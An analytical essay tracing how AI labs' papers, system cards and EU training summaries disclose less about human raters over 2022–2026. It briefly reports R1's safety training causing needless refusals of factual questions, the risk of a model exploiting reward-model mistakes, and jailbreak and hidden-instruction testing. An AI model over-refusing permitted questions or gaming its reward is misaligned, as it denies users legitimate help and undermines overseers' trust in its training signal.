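The people who supply the questions still have a large influence. If all 16 answers to a question are right, or all are wrong, none is better than the average and the model learns nothing about how to solve it. Useful questions are therefore those the model gets right sometimes but not always. The tests also matter, because a program that passes them but fails in a case they don't cover earns the same reward as one that works.

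R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For R1, the version meant for general use, DeepSeek collected thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style. It designed a readable layout with a summary at the end and threw out responses that were hard to read.

DeepSeek also rewarded the model for the share of words in the intended language. This slightly lowered the model's performance, but DeepSeek says it kept the reward because people prefer readable reasoning. A program could apply this preference by counting words, so no rater had to score the results.

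### Who judged the answers that a program could not check?

For general requests, such as writing and open-ended questions, DeepSeek trained a reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers. *DeepSeek-R1* describes this reward model as a way to capture human preferences, but DeepSeek used an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, to compare the answers. It ran each comparison four times, shuffling which answer came first, and kept only the pairs whose average scores differed by more than one point. It also kept the preferred and rejected answers similar in length overall, so that the reward model would not learn to favor long ones.

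The 66,000 pairs represent at least 264,000 judgments, not counting those on discarded pairs. At the prices Banerjee and colleagues estimated, these judgments would have cost about $2,600 to $5,300. Having a human compare each pair once would have cost about $86,000.

Discarding close calls makes the remaining data look more consistent, as it did for Llama 3. When the judge is an AI, it also removes many of the pairs people would be most likely to disagree on. Human preferences could still have reached R1 indirectly, through whatever people taught DeepSeek-V3 about good answers. Finding out whose preferences those were would require looking into DeepSeek-V3's raters.

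The wording of the judge's instructions came from Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests on which R1 later scored 92.3, with a version of GPT-4 as the judge. A model trained on one AI judge's verdicts may do well with another judge that follows similar instructions, so the score is weak evidence about what people prefer.

DeepSeek's safety data consist of 106,000 prompts with answers marked "safe" or "unsafe" under predefined guidelines. The main text of the paper does not state whether people or a model applied the labels, or who wrote the guidelines.

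These choices affected which questions R1 would answer. On a benchmark of short factual questions in Chinese, it answered 63.7% correctly, compared with 68.0% for DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek attributes the lower score mainly to R1's tendency to refuse certain questions after its safety training. It reports that R1 could have scored over 70% without that training. A person judging the answers might have found some of the refusals needlessly cautious, or might have agreed with them.

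In the last stage of R1's reinforcement learning, DeepSeek used the preference and safety rewards for only the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because with more steps the model may learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Even these 400 steps can affect every conversational answer.

DeepSeek did rely on human annotation where it had no reliable automatic reward, and its credits name two people who led the data labeling. It also considered rewarding individual steps of reasoning, but found that human labeling of steps was hard to scale up and that automatic labeling might not be good enough. A reward model for steps would also have given R1 another target to exploit.

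### Did the revised DeepSeek paper add facts about people?

DeepSeek posted the first version of its paper in January 2025, and *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version that September. In a brief passage on preferences in the first version, DeepSeek says it used reward models for general requests and followed the procedure it had developed for DeepSeek-V3, with a similar mix of preference pairs and prompts. A reader could easily have assumed that people had compared the answers.

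The longer, revised text of *DeepSeek-R1* removes that ambiguity for helpfulness. It gives the number of pairs, names the model that judged them, and explains how DeepSeek filtered the results. It adds the number of safety labels and refers readers to a supplement for more about the training data.

These additions are useful to anyone who wants to repeat the work. DeepSeek discloses which model it used as the judge and what prompt it gave the model, which are the closest equivalents of screening and instructions for human raters. The closest equivalent of agreement would be how often the judge gives the same verdict when it sees a pair again, or how often its verdict matches a person's. Because DeepSeek asked the judge four times, it had the data to calculate the first of these.

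### What has Anthropic written about its crowd workers?

Anthropic's May 2025 *System Card* for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 has a two-sentence section headed "Crowd workers". Anthropic writes that it partners with data work platforms to engage people for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". It commits to working only with platforms that share its belief in "fair and ethical compensation to workers" and that maintain safe working practices "regardless of location".

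The passage shows that people were still choosing between Claude's answers in 2025, so Anthropic had not left all such choices to a model under Constitutional AI. In the same introduction, Anthropic names human feedback as one of its training techniques and lists data from "data-labeling services and paid contractors" among its sources. That data could include example solutions and tasks, but Anthropic does not describe what those contractors produced.

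The section touches on three of the nine disclosure items. It describes the recruitment channel without naming a platform, and lists the tasks without indicating whether the same people did all of them. It describes pay only as "fair and ethical", whereas Ganguli and colleagues had published Anthropic's rates in 2022. Google's promise of a local living wage was also more specific, since outsiders can look up the living wage for a given place.

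The phrase "regardless of location" suggests that the platforms employ people in several countries. Anthropic's 2022 red team worked entirely in the United States. If the pool has become international since then, the old demographic surveys would be a poor guide to it even if they were recent.

Simon Willison's *System Card* puts Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 at 120 pages, nearly three times the length of the card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and calls its description of the training data vague. Twenty-two of those pages discuss the model's possible welfare, while the section on crowd workers, including their pay and safety, has 65 words. Anthropic states that the card is mainly about safety testing, and the sections on its carbon footprint and usage policy, on the same page, are just as brief. The difference in length therefore reflects the card's purpose as well as how much Anthropic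 chose to disclose about workers.

### Has the wording changed from card to card?

Anthropic reused the passage almost word for word a year later, in the card for Claude Opus 4.8, which came out in May 2026. ConductAtlas, a site that compares companies' policies, reproduces the newer version. The only differences are an added "are" and the documents said to contain Anthropic's standards for workers' wellness. The 2025 card referred to Anthropic's "Inbound Services Agreement" and linked to it, while the 2026 card referred to its "procurement contracts". Companies don't usually publish their contracts with suppliers, so readers of the 2026 card have no document to look up.

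Anthropic also kept the heading in the card for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and in the joint card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the forum LessWrong, gives the joint card's length as 319 pages. The card for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, still has the section. It starts on the same page as the next section, so it takes up less than a page.

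The Opus 4 and Opus 4.8 passages list the same three jobs. This repetition has some value, because it shows that Anthropic still considers the statement true, but a standard passage can stay the same while the work changes. Claude's tasks expanded a great deal between these releases, especially in programming and office work, and the workers who can judge a long piece of software are probably different from those who can judge a chat.

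### How much of the safety judging do machines now do?

Anthropic sent each Claude 4 model tens of thousands of prompts to test whether it would comply with plainly harmful requests. An automatic grader checked the answers and judged 98.43% of Claude Opus 4's harmless (±0.30 percentage points). Forty raters could not easily have done the same work in the time available before a release.

The margin does not account for mistakes by the grader. If the grader wrongly flagged 1% of harmless answers, almost a full percentage point of the 1.57% it flagged would be false alarms, more than three times the stated margin. Any harmful answers it missed would make the reported rate lower instead. Anthropic's account of this test does not include how often a person agreed with the grader, so readers cannot tell how large either error was.

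That figure would be the modern counterpart of the rater–researcher agreement that labs published in 2022, and producing it would take relatively little work. Two people could each read the same 500 answers, and the lab could then report how often they agreed with each other and how often each agreed with the grader. Harmful answers are rare in this test, so the sample would need to include extra answers that the grader had flagged.

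Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* model card states in a note that a set of internal safety results comes from "automated evaluations and not human evaluation or red teaming".

### What did OpenAI write about people in its GPT-6 Astra card?

OpenAI released the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* in September 2026 with what was then its most capable broadly deployed model. The section on data and training has one sentence about the data, in which OpenAI writes that it trained the model on "diverse datasets" and filtered them, partly to reduce personal information. The rest of the section is mainly about reinforcement learning, which OpenAI says teaches its reasoning models to try different strategies, recognize mistakes and follow its guidelines.

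That section does not mention labelers, trainers or vendors. It is much more general than the InstructGPT paper, which described each group of raters and what it did. OpenAI could have mentioned people when it discussed the guidelines, since somebody must write them and decide whether an answer complies.

People do appear in the card's safety sections. OpenAI drew some of its most difficult test requests from "adversarial human red-teaming", and it has people on call to stop the model's work if automatic monitoring raises an alarm. OpenAI also names Gray Swan, an outside company that helped test whether malicious instructions hidden in other material could mislead the model. As with GPT-4, some of the testers are easier to identify than the people behind the training data.

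Models also did much of the attacking. To test GPT-6 Astra's resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), OpenAI used prompts written by attacker models. Half of the prompts in each test came from an attacker model that had produced none of the training data.

OpenAI had taken the same precaution with InstructGPT by using held-out raters. The newer check has a similar weakness, because the attacker models could all miss the same things, just as raters from the same two companies could have similar preferences.

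Automatic evaluations can go wrong, so somebody has to check them. According to the change log at the top of the card, OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, on September 22, nineteen days after the release, because it had misconfigured the earlier evaluation.

### How has Google described Gemini's preference data?

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Flash* model card lists the post-training data as "vetted instruction tuning data", which pairs instructions with responses, and "human preference and tool-use data". The *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* instead lists instruction tuning data, reinforcement learning data and "human-preference data".

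Google barely changed the phrase about preferences, but it added a mention of reinforcement learning data, which is consistent with the growing use of automatic rewards. It also dropped the word "vetted", which had implied that someone or something checked the examples. That one change is too little evidence to conclude that Google stopped checking them.

Neither phrase identifies whose preferences Google used. They could have come from paid raters, Google employees or users who clicked on the better of two answers. The difference matters because users choose according to what they want for themselves, while paid raters usually follow a company's instructions.

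Later cards refer readers to earlier ones. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* refers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for information about training data and how Google processed them. The Gemini 3.7 Flash card refers to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card for its safety policies and general approach to evaluation. This avoids repetition and makes sense when a new model is a revision of an old one. But if Google had hired new raters for the revision, a reader who followed the reference would find only the description of the older data.

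### Do developers who release their models say more about raters?

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has them can run the model on suitable hardware, modify it and study its behavior without the developer's permission. A company that gives away the weights has given up much of its control over the product, so it might seem more likely to describe the people who helped produce them.

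The evidence for this is thin. DeepSeek released R1's weights and described its methods at length, but the main text of the revised paper gives much more detail about the AI judge than about human annotators. Meta released Llama 4's weights but did not name its data vendors.

Google's Gemma 4 is another open-weight model. NVIDIA offers a version of it on its website and fills in a standard form for it. The form lists the labeling method for the training data as "Undisclosed" and for the evaluation data as a mixture of automatic and human labeling. It covers only the method of labeling, which is less than any of the nine disclosure items would require.

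Outsiders who have a model's weights can test whether it favors long answers, for example, or refuses more often in one language than in another, but they can't tell from its behavior whether such a tendency came from raters, a rubric or an AI judge.

Open weights also let one company's raters influence another company's models. DeepSeek used 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning problems that R1 or a predecessor had solved, to train smaller models that others had released. One of these was a version of Llama 3.3 that Meta had already trained as an assistant. The resulting model probably reflects both the preferences of Meta's raters and the choices of DeepSeek's AI judge, so no single company could fully describe the people who shaped it.

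### What did the EU's training summaries add?

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models there to publish a summary of their training content. The companies use a common form, so readers can compare their answers. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is seven pages long. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, and Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), for the Gemini 3 Pro family, are eight pages each.

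The form has headings for public datasets, private datasets from other companies, material collected from websites, user data, synthetic data (data that models generate) and "other sources". It has no heading for people a company pays to write or judge answers.

| | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | Google, Gemini 3 Pro family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference data | Not mentioned | Used during reinforcement learning | "Human-preference data" in post-training |
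| People who made data for the company | Vendors and "experienced professionals" | Employees who used internal models | Its "workforce" |
| Product users | ChatGPT and Codex, subject to settings | Users who allow it or report feedback | Users of Google products, including Gemini Apps |
| Content of "other sources" | Data created by OpenAI and its vendors | Physical texts | Data from business operations or the workforce |

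OpenAI's answer under "other sources" is the most informative. OpenAI writes that it and its vendors create data to improve its models on many kinds of tasks, and that it worked with experienced professionals on examples of "real-world knowledge work". This confirms that people built tasks or wrote solutions for GPT-6 Astra, and that OpenAI looked for professional experience in at least some of them. OpenAI does not name the vendors or professions, or say how many people took part.

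OpenAI dated this summary one day before it released the system card, whose section on training data does not mention vendors or professionals. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's system card has a section on crowd workers, but its training summary, published the same month, covers none of the nine disclosure items. Which company appears to have used outside workers may therefore depend on whether a reader consults only the summaries or only the cards' introductory sections on training.

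Anthropic had a reason to leave out crowd workers, since the form has no question about them. It could also have counted their work under private datasets from third parties, which it describes only as covering "diverse domains and content types". Google's summary also omits the nine items. The word "workforce" in that summary could mean employees, temporary staff or everyone who works for Google's vendors.

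The summary for Claude Opus 5 mentions a group that the passages on crowd workers leave out, Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic writes that it may train on data from their use of unreleased models. OpenAI's researchers influenced InstructGPT mainly through the instructions they gave to raters. If a company trains on its employees' conversations, their questions and reactions may influence the next model more directly, and these employees are unlikely to resemble the public.

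The form is also a poor guide to raters' influence, because it sorts training data by volume. All three companies report text in the largest category or describe the model's text data in very general terms, and OpenAI and Anthropic both give a total of more than 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). If each of the 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 had contained 1,000 tokens, they would have added up to about one part in 7,000 of 10 trillion. That amount of data can determine how a model speaks to everyone without noticeably changing the total.

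The entries on synthetic data suggest that people who rated earlier models may also have influenced later ones. OpenAI used GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 to generate some of GPT-6 Astra's training data, and Google used other Gemini 3 models to generate its own synthetic data. If raters' judgments had trained those models toward a certain tone or degree of caution, some of that tendency could have carried over into the text the models produced. A complete account of the people who influenced GPT-6 Astra would then have to include raters who worked only on earlier models.

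## How large is the decline, and is it a fair comparison?

The table below applies the same standard to every document. An item is "stated" if the document gives at least one specific fact about it, even if the account is incomplete. It is "general" if the document gives only a general assurance, such as a promise of fair pay with no rate or a mention of unnamed vendors. The table covers people who compared, graded or wrote answers, but not testers who only attacked a finished model. Sparrow is again Google's baseline for 2022.

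"Silent" is more certain in some rows than in others. The entries for GPT-4 and Gemini are based on the main text, plus one footnote for GPT-4. Those for later models are based mostly on the passages about training data and raters, so a lab may have disclosed a detail elsewhere in a long document.

| Document | Pool size | Recruitment | Screening | Instructions | Agreement | Demographics | Pay | Spread of work | Tasks |
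|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (March 2022) | stated | stated | stated | stated | stated | stated | general | stated | stated |
| Anthropic's assistant and red-teaming papers (April and August 2022) | stated | stated | stated | stated | stated | stated | stated | stated | stated |
| Sparrow (September 2022) | silent | stated | stated | stated | stated | stated | general | stated | stated |
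| GPT-4 (March 2023) | silent | general | silent | stated | silent | silent | general | silent | stated |
| Llama 2 (July 2023) | silent | general | stated | stated | stated | silent | silent | stated | stated |
| Gemini (2023) | silent | general | silent | general | silent | general | general | stated | stated |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet addendum (June 2024) | silent | silent | general | general | silent | silent | silent | silent | stated |
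| Llama 3 (2024) | silent | silent | silent | general | silent | silent | silent | silent | stated |
| Llama 4 card (April 2025) | silent | general | silent | silent | silent | silent | silent | silent | silent |
| Claude Opus 4 card (May 2025) | silent | general | silent | silent | silent | silent | general | silent | stated |
| Gemini 3 Pro card and EU summary (2025–2026) | silent | silent | silent | silent | silent | silent | silent | silent | silent |
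| Claude Opus 4.8 card (May 2026) | silent | general | silent | silent | silent | silent | general | silent | stated |
| GPT-6 Astra card and EU summary (September 2026) | silent | general | general | silent | silent | silent | silent | silent | general |

In the rows for 2022, 24 of 27 cells (89%) are "stated". The share falls to 11 of 45 (24%) for 2023 and 2024, and to 2 of 45 (4%) for 2025 and 2026. Those last two "stated" cells refer to the same list of three jobs, which Anthropic reused from one card to the next.

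The exact percentages depend on the choice of documents, and combining two Anthropic papers in one row slightly exaggerates the decline by raising the 2022 figure. The rule for "stated" makes the decline look smaller, because it counts OpenAI's one-sentence description of what it asked GPT-4's labelers to judge as much as the long excerpt from InstructGPT's instructions.

### Which facts disappeared first?

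Labs stopped disclosing pool size and demographics first. All three rows for 2022 have demographics and two have the number of raters, but no later row has specifics on either. Disclosures about screening and rater agreement continued until July 2023, though only at Meta. Labs described raters' tasks for the longest, perhaps because it is hard to mention human feedback without indicating what people did.

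The labs still mention recruitment and pay, but mostly in general assurances. Pay disclosure has declined only slightly because the labs seldom stated pay rates before. Among these documents, only Anthropic's red-teaming paper stated any.

Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI* (2024) quotes the footnote containing OpenAI's two assurances about GPT-4's annotators, that they can refuse tasks they find unpleasant and that they receive "a market wage commensurate with the work they deliver". For sensitive material, OpenAI used mandatory breaks and blurred or grayscale images. It also surveyed vendor-managed workers about their wellness. OpenAI therefore disclosed more in the GPT-4 report about how it protected its raters than about who they were. It gave no country or pay rate, however, so outsiders can't check what "market wage" meant.

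### What does the Foundation Model Transparency Index measure?

In October 2023, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) introduced an independent measure of disclosure, scoring ten AI developers on 100 indicators. Each indicator is worth one point and covers one fact about a developer's main model. Two researchers score each indicator independently and settle any disagreement, and the developer can then contest the result.

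Seven of the original indicators concerned data labor: which phases of data work involved people, who employed them, where they were, their wages, instructions and protections, and which third parties helped develop the model. A separate indicator covered the characteristics of the people who created the data, and no developer met it in 2023.

None of these indicators covers pool size, screening, agreement between raters or how the work was distributed, so a company could earn every data-labor point without publishing any agreement figures.

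The ten developers earned 12 of the 70 data-labor points in 2023, or 17%. Six of those 12 points went to BLOOMZ, a model from an open research collaboration hosted by Hugging Face. The other nine developers earned 6 of 63, or about 10%. The index began after the GPT-4 report and Llama 2, so it doesn't measure how far disclosure had already fallen since 2022.

The next edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024), kept the same indicators but asked companies to submit reports. The average overall score rose from 37 to 58, but most developers still disclosed little in some areas, including data labor. OpenAI earned one of the seven data labor points for GPT-4, as it had in 2023. The 2024 point was for the footnote on protections.

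Some of the new information about labor in 2024 came from companies clarifying that they used no human labor to create their training data. Such a statement can earn points, so a higher labor score does not always mean that readers learned more about raters.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) replaced the seven indicators with three on new human-made data: the main sources, the instructions, and labor practices. To earn the point for labor practices, a company must now disclose workers' pay as an amount in a currency, any country with at least a quarter of the workers, and the workers' protections. It can also earn the point by disclosing that it does not know. None of the four labs earned any of the three points.

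| Developer | Data-labor points, 2023 | Human-data points, 2025 | Change in overall score, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2 of 7 (Claude 2) | 0 of 3 (Claude 4) | −5 |
| Google | 0 of 7 (PaLM 2) | 0 of 3 (Gemini 2.5) | −6 |
| Meta | 2 of 7 (Llama 2) | 0 of 3 (Llama 4) | −29 |
| OpenAI | 1 of 7 (GPT-4) | 0 of 3 (o3) | −14 |

The zeros partly reflect the stricter standard. GPT-4's footnote would have scored zero in 2025 because it gives neither a pay rate nor a country. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* credits Anthropic with disclosing significant information about protections, including wellbeing standards for vendors, but awards no point because Anthropic gave no information on pay. It also awards none for the instructions Anthropic published in earlier research, because it is unclear whether they still apply.

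The entries differ in substance despite the identical scores. According to Anthropic's entry, its human-made data come from internal teams and a variety of outside vendors. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* shows that Google answered the question about instructions by citing a guideline that it should give workers "verified instructions and/or training materials", but Google has not published the instructions its raters receive. All three entries in CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* read "Not disclosed", as do CRFM's entries for Meta.

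### Did transparency really fall from 58 to 40?

The average overall score in 2025 was 40.69, about 17 points lower than in 2024. The two averages are hard to compare because only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same. Wan and colleagues wrote 55 new ones and derived the other 36 from old ones, often with stricter requirements.

The set of companies changed too. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) lists four newcomers, all with low scores: DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), xAI (14) and Midjourney (14). Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 49, so they account for roughly half of the apparent drop. Of the nine companies in both editions, seven scored lower and two, IBM and Writer, scored higher.

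Participation also fell. Stanford CRFM says 74% of the companies it contacted agreed to submit reports in 2024, but only 30% did in 2025. Anthropic was among those that did not, so the researchers prepared its initial report themselves. Participating can raise a company's score. In 2025, scores rose by an average of 9.71 points after companies responded to the first draft.

The researchers report that two of their own raters gave the same score in 89.4% of 1,300 cases. If about 31% of the indicators earned a point at that stage, as the later rise suggests, chance agreement would have been about 57%, and agreement corrected for chance about 0.75. The scoring is therefore fairly consistent, and the main difficulty in comparing years is that the researchers changed what they scored.

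One way to make the comparison fairer is to apply the 2025 standard to the 2022 papers. Anthropic's two papers would probably have earned all three points, because between them they give the data sources, instructions, pay rates, and the workers' country and protections. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper would probably have earned the point for sources and perhaps the one for instructions, but not the one for labor practices, because it gives no pay rate. Anthropic's Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3 earned none of the three points.

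This comparison uses the same standard throughout, but it is imperfect. Claude 4 probably drew on far more sources of human data than Anthropic's first assistant, so a complete answer would take more work.

No 2026 edition of the index appears to have come out by early December. Wan and colleagues' 2026 paper in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* covers the 2025 edition, which has no scores for models such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.

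### Were the papers from 2022 a different kind of document?

The main objection to the comparison is that InstructGPT and Anthropic's first assistant were described in research papers about a method, while the later documents accompany products. The raters were part of the experiment, so other researchers needed to know about them to judge the results. The change in the type of document alone would leave readers with less information about raters, even if the labs had become no more secretive.

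The kind of document clearly affects how much a lab discloses. System cards and model cards have the emptiest rows in the table, and Wan and colleagues found that companies' technical reports and model cards generally omit even essential facts about the model itself. DeepSeek described its AI judge in much more detail in the revised paper than in the first version.

But a release document can describe raters well. *Llama 2*, which Meta published to accompany a model that anyone could download, gives specific facts on five of the nine items. The GPT-4 report, published four months earlier, gives them on two. Meta's Llama 3 report gives them on only one, although it is also a technical report on an openly released model. A shift from research papers to product documents cannot explain the drop between the two Llama reports.

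There is a similar decline without the 2022 papers. The five release documents from 2023 and 2024 give specific facts on an average of 2.2 items, compared with 0.4 for the 2025 and 2026 documents. Some of that drop is due to the move from long reports to cards, but companies choose which to publish.

The 2025 index provides another test, because it included direct questions about the sources of human-made data, the instructions and the workers' conditions. Google, Meta and OpenAI all submitted their own reports, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). They had at least four weeks to respond, but none gave enough information to earn a point on these questions. IBM earned every point for data acquisition, so a company can answer them. Disclosure is easier for IBM, however, because it sells mainly to businesses and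 its model cost only $10 million in total, by its own account.

OpenAI's wording also became vaguer from one system card to another. The o3 card, as Stanford CRFM quotes it, lists information that "human trainers and researchers provide or generate" among the training data. The equivalent section of the GPT-6 Astra card doesn't mention trainers.

### Did the detail move to other publications?

The labs still seem to disclose some details about the people who supply their data when they publish research. A Meta-led study of people's values by Zhang and colleagues, from 2025, gave the number of participants and countries. Those participants were the subject of the study, however, and Meta's model card for Llama 4, from the same year, has no such facts about raters.

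OpenAI's separate publications may also contain disclosures about its raters. Its health test, HealthBench, involved a cohort of physicians, and its 2025 collective alignment work sought the public's views on how its models should behave. Both concern people whose judgments OpenAI considered important, and are more like the research papers of 2022 than a system card is.

Like information about outside testers, these publications can't replace facts about raters, because they describe different people. Views gathered from the public may influence the rules a company writes, but the raters who apply those rules could come from a narrower group. To fill the gaps in the table, a lab would have to state which group of people helped train or evaluate a particular model.

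The objection therefore explains part of the decline. The drop from eight specific items for InstructGPT to two for GPT-4 reflects both a change in the kind of document and a loss of detail. The drop from five to one between Llama 2 and Llama 3 is better evidence of a real loss, but it comes from one company. Anthropic's cards show no further decline between 2025 and 2026.

### What can't readers check when a report is silent?

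Without facts about the spread of the work, readers can't tell whether a few people supplied most of the data. A standard formula converts an uneven pool into the number of equally busy raters that would be just as concentrated:

effective pool size = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

Each s is one person's share of the work. Anthropic's red team had 324 members, about 50 of whom made 80% of the attacks. If the attacks were split evenly among those 50 and evenly among the rest, the effective size was about 77. Any unevenness within either group would make it smaller. Readers can't make the same estimate for Llama 2 because they have only the total number of comparisons.

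Having a few raters make most of the judgments also limits how far a result applies to other people. If ten raters made most of the judgments in a test on thousands of prompts, like OpenAI's for GPT-4, the test would still rely on a small sample of people, and giving the same ten more prompts would not change that.

Readers also can't tell whether raters outside the pool would agree with those inside it. The InstructGPT paper included some evidence on this from OpenAI's held-out raters. Outsiders can ask new people to judge a finished model, as Petrova and colleagues did, but without the original pairs of answers and the original raters' choices, they can't check whether those people would have chosen the same answers.

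Finally, a win rate alone doesn't reveal how much people disagreed. If a lab published both the win rate, w, and the raw agreement between raters, a, readers could estimate how much opinion varied from prompt to prompt:

variance across prompts = w(1 − w) − (1 − a)/2

This assumes no ties and that raters judge independently. For a new model that wins 70% of comparisons, about the rate for GPT-4, the variance rises from zero when raters agree 58% of the time, with every prompt splitting them 70/30, to 0.21 when they always agree.

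InstructGPT's training raters agreed 73% of the time. At that rate, the variance is 0.075, a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points. This would fit, for example, if 97% of people preferred the new model on half of the prompts and 43% did on the other half. Most people would then prefer the old model on half of all prompts, which a reader could not tell from the 70% alone.

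## What do outside sources show about the rater pools of today?

Large groups of people still rate AI answers, including for companies whose release documents barely mention these raters. The best evidence is about OpenAI, where leaked documents and contractors' accounts from September 2026 describe far more people than the 40 or so who worked on InstructGPT. The evidence about Google comes mainly from people employed by its vendors. There is much less evidence about Anthropic and Meta.

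### How many people rate answers for OpenAI?

Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, for the news site 404 Media, that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the chatbot's replies. Cox saw instruction guides, Slack channels, the rating system and actual users' prompts, and spoke with someone who works with the prompts. This is strong evidence about how the project works. OpenAI's replies to 404 Media addressed how it protects users' privacy.

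A week later, Cox (2026) gave a much larger number in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*. According to an internal document, some projects for OpenAI can include more than ten thousand contractors. Cox also interviewed three people who had worked on OpenAI projects. Two of them worked for Mercor, a data vendor whose clients also include Anthropic and Meta.

Ten thousand contractors would be about 250 times the InstructGPT team, but the two numbers may not be comparable, because the larger one could include people who signed up and did very little, people who write tasks, and people who check other contractors' work. If a fifth of the 10,000 did four fifths of the work, the formula for effective pool size gives the equivalent of about 3,100 raters sharing the work equally, which is still far more than OpenAI used in 2022.

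Contractors may also be unable to tell reporters which lab their work was for, because vendors don't always name the client. In an advertisement titled *ChatGPT Power User*, for example, Mercor asks people to share their personal ChatGPT history with a "research organization".

### What do the contractors on Project Lily do?

Contractors pick a task from a dashboard, read a real user's prompt, which can include a whole conversation, and summarize what they think the user wants. Then they rate and critique a set of answers that ChatGPT generated.

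InstructGPT's raters also read real customers' prompts, but Project Lily's contractors sometimes see a "user memories summary" too, which describes what the person has used ChatGPT for and may include where they live. These details could help a contractor guess what the user wanted. The written summaries would also let OpenAI check whether two contractors had understood a request the same way before it compared their ratings.

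One of the guides calls for answers in a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026), which summarizes 404 Media's reporting, adds that contractors check answers for condescension, emojis, flattery and too much "AI-speak". They also mark down answers in which ChatGPT pretends to be human. It may write "I found some information", but not "I know what that's like".

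These contractors largely apply OpenAI's rules, so in Coyne's terms they extend the designers' judgment, and readers would mainly need the full guides. Readers would also need to know which version applied, because one reviewer complained that the rules constantly change and often conflict. Two contractors could therefore disagree simply because they had learned different rules.

Project Lily covers only part of the human work on ChatGPT. Its contractors flag obvious factual mistakes but do not otherwise grade accuracy. Tech Times UK notes that this suggests other teams do. The project is also separate from the teams that look for users who may harm themselves or others. It is unclear whether OpenAI uses the ratings for training, as Cox describes, for evaluation, as Tech Times UK describes, or for both.

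### What does OpenAI's work pay?

Project Lily reportedly pays more than $50 an hour for work that one reviewer called "very rote". That is over three times the $15 an hour that Alexej Savreux mentioned for his earlier work on ChatGPT. We can't tell from either figure what OpenAI's other contractors earn.

Specialists can earn more. In The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, a person involved in one project said that at least 300 people earned $100 an hour answering PhD-level questions. OpenAI used the answers to help its models handle similar requests from customers. One task was to compare methods for studying DNA variants and make a recommendation for a lab with less than $50,000 to spend.

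Each question took about two hours to answer, which cost about $200 in wages. Banerjee and colleagues put the cost of an ordinary human comparison at $1.30. The difference helps explain why a company might describe some of these people as "experienced professionals" in its EU summary without giving a number. A project with 300 experts could cost about as much as one with 10,000 general contractors but affect different parts of a model.

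### How has OpenAI responded?

OpenAI told 404 Media that before contractors see conversations, it runs them through Privacy Filter, software meant to remove personal information. The company acknowledges that the filter can miss some of this information, especially in short texts. Contractors do not see usernames, and their guide includes instructions to escalate tasks that contain personal information or raise safety concerns.

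404 Media also asked OpenAI where it tells users that people may read their chats. The company did not answer at first, but pointed to a help page after the story came out, according to *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026).

The story soon led to a proposed class action. According to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*, two ChatGPT users accuse OpenAI of misleading them about their privacy and allege that outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent. Nobody has established that number, and a complaint is weaker evidence than the documents Cox saw. If the case goes ahead, though, OpenAI might have to produce records about its vendors.

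Privacy law may not help much with the nine disclosure items. Constantin cites a September 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that companies must tell people before passing on their data, even if the recipient cannot identify them. A company could comply by telling users that contractors read their chats, without saying how many contractors there are, how it chose them or how often they agree.

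### Are the ratings still human?

OpenAI's vendors forbid contractors to use AI for their ratings, but some do it anyway. Two of the contractors Cox interviewed said people had lost their jobs over it. One admitted using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work. Another said "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands. Mercor told 404 Media that its contracts prohibit the practice and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done it. These accounts don't establish what share of contractors use AI, and a count of those caught would miss anyone who avoided detection.

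The vendors use other contractors to catch those who submit AI-generated work. According to an internal document, these reviewers should not use AI-detection software, which it describes as unreliable, or explain their suspicions to the people they are checking. They look for repetitive wording, certain kinds of punctuation and suspiciously fast work. Honest contractors who write that way or work quickly could also come under suspicion.

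Secret use of AI could raise agreement between raters while making the data less human, which is a problem for anyone who uses agreement to measure quality. Two contractors who paste the same answers into the same chatbot will often get the same verdict. On helpfulness, the two AI judges that Banerjee and colleagues tested agreed slightly more often than two researchers did. If OpenAI published an agreement rate of 80%, readers would also need to know how the company had checked for AI use.

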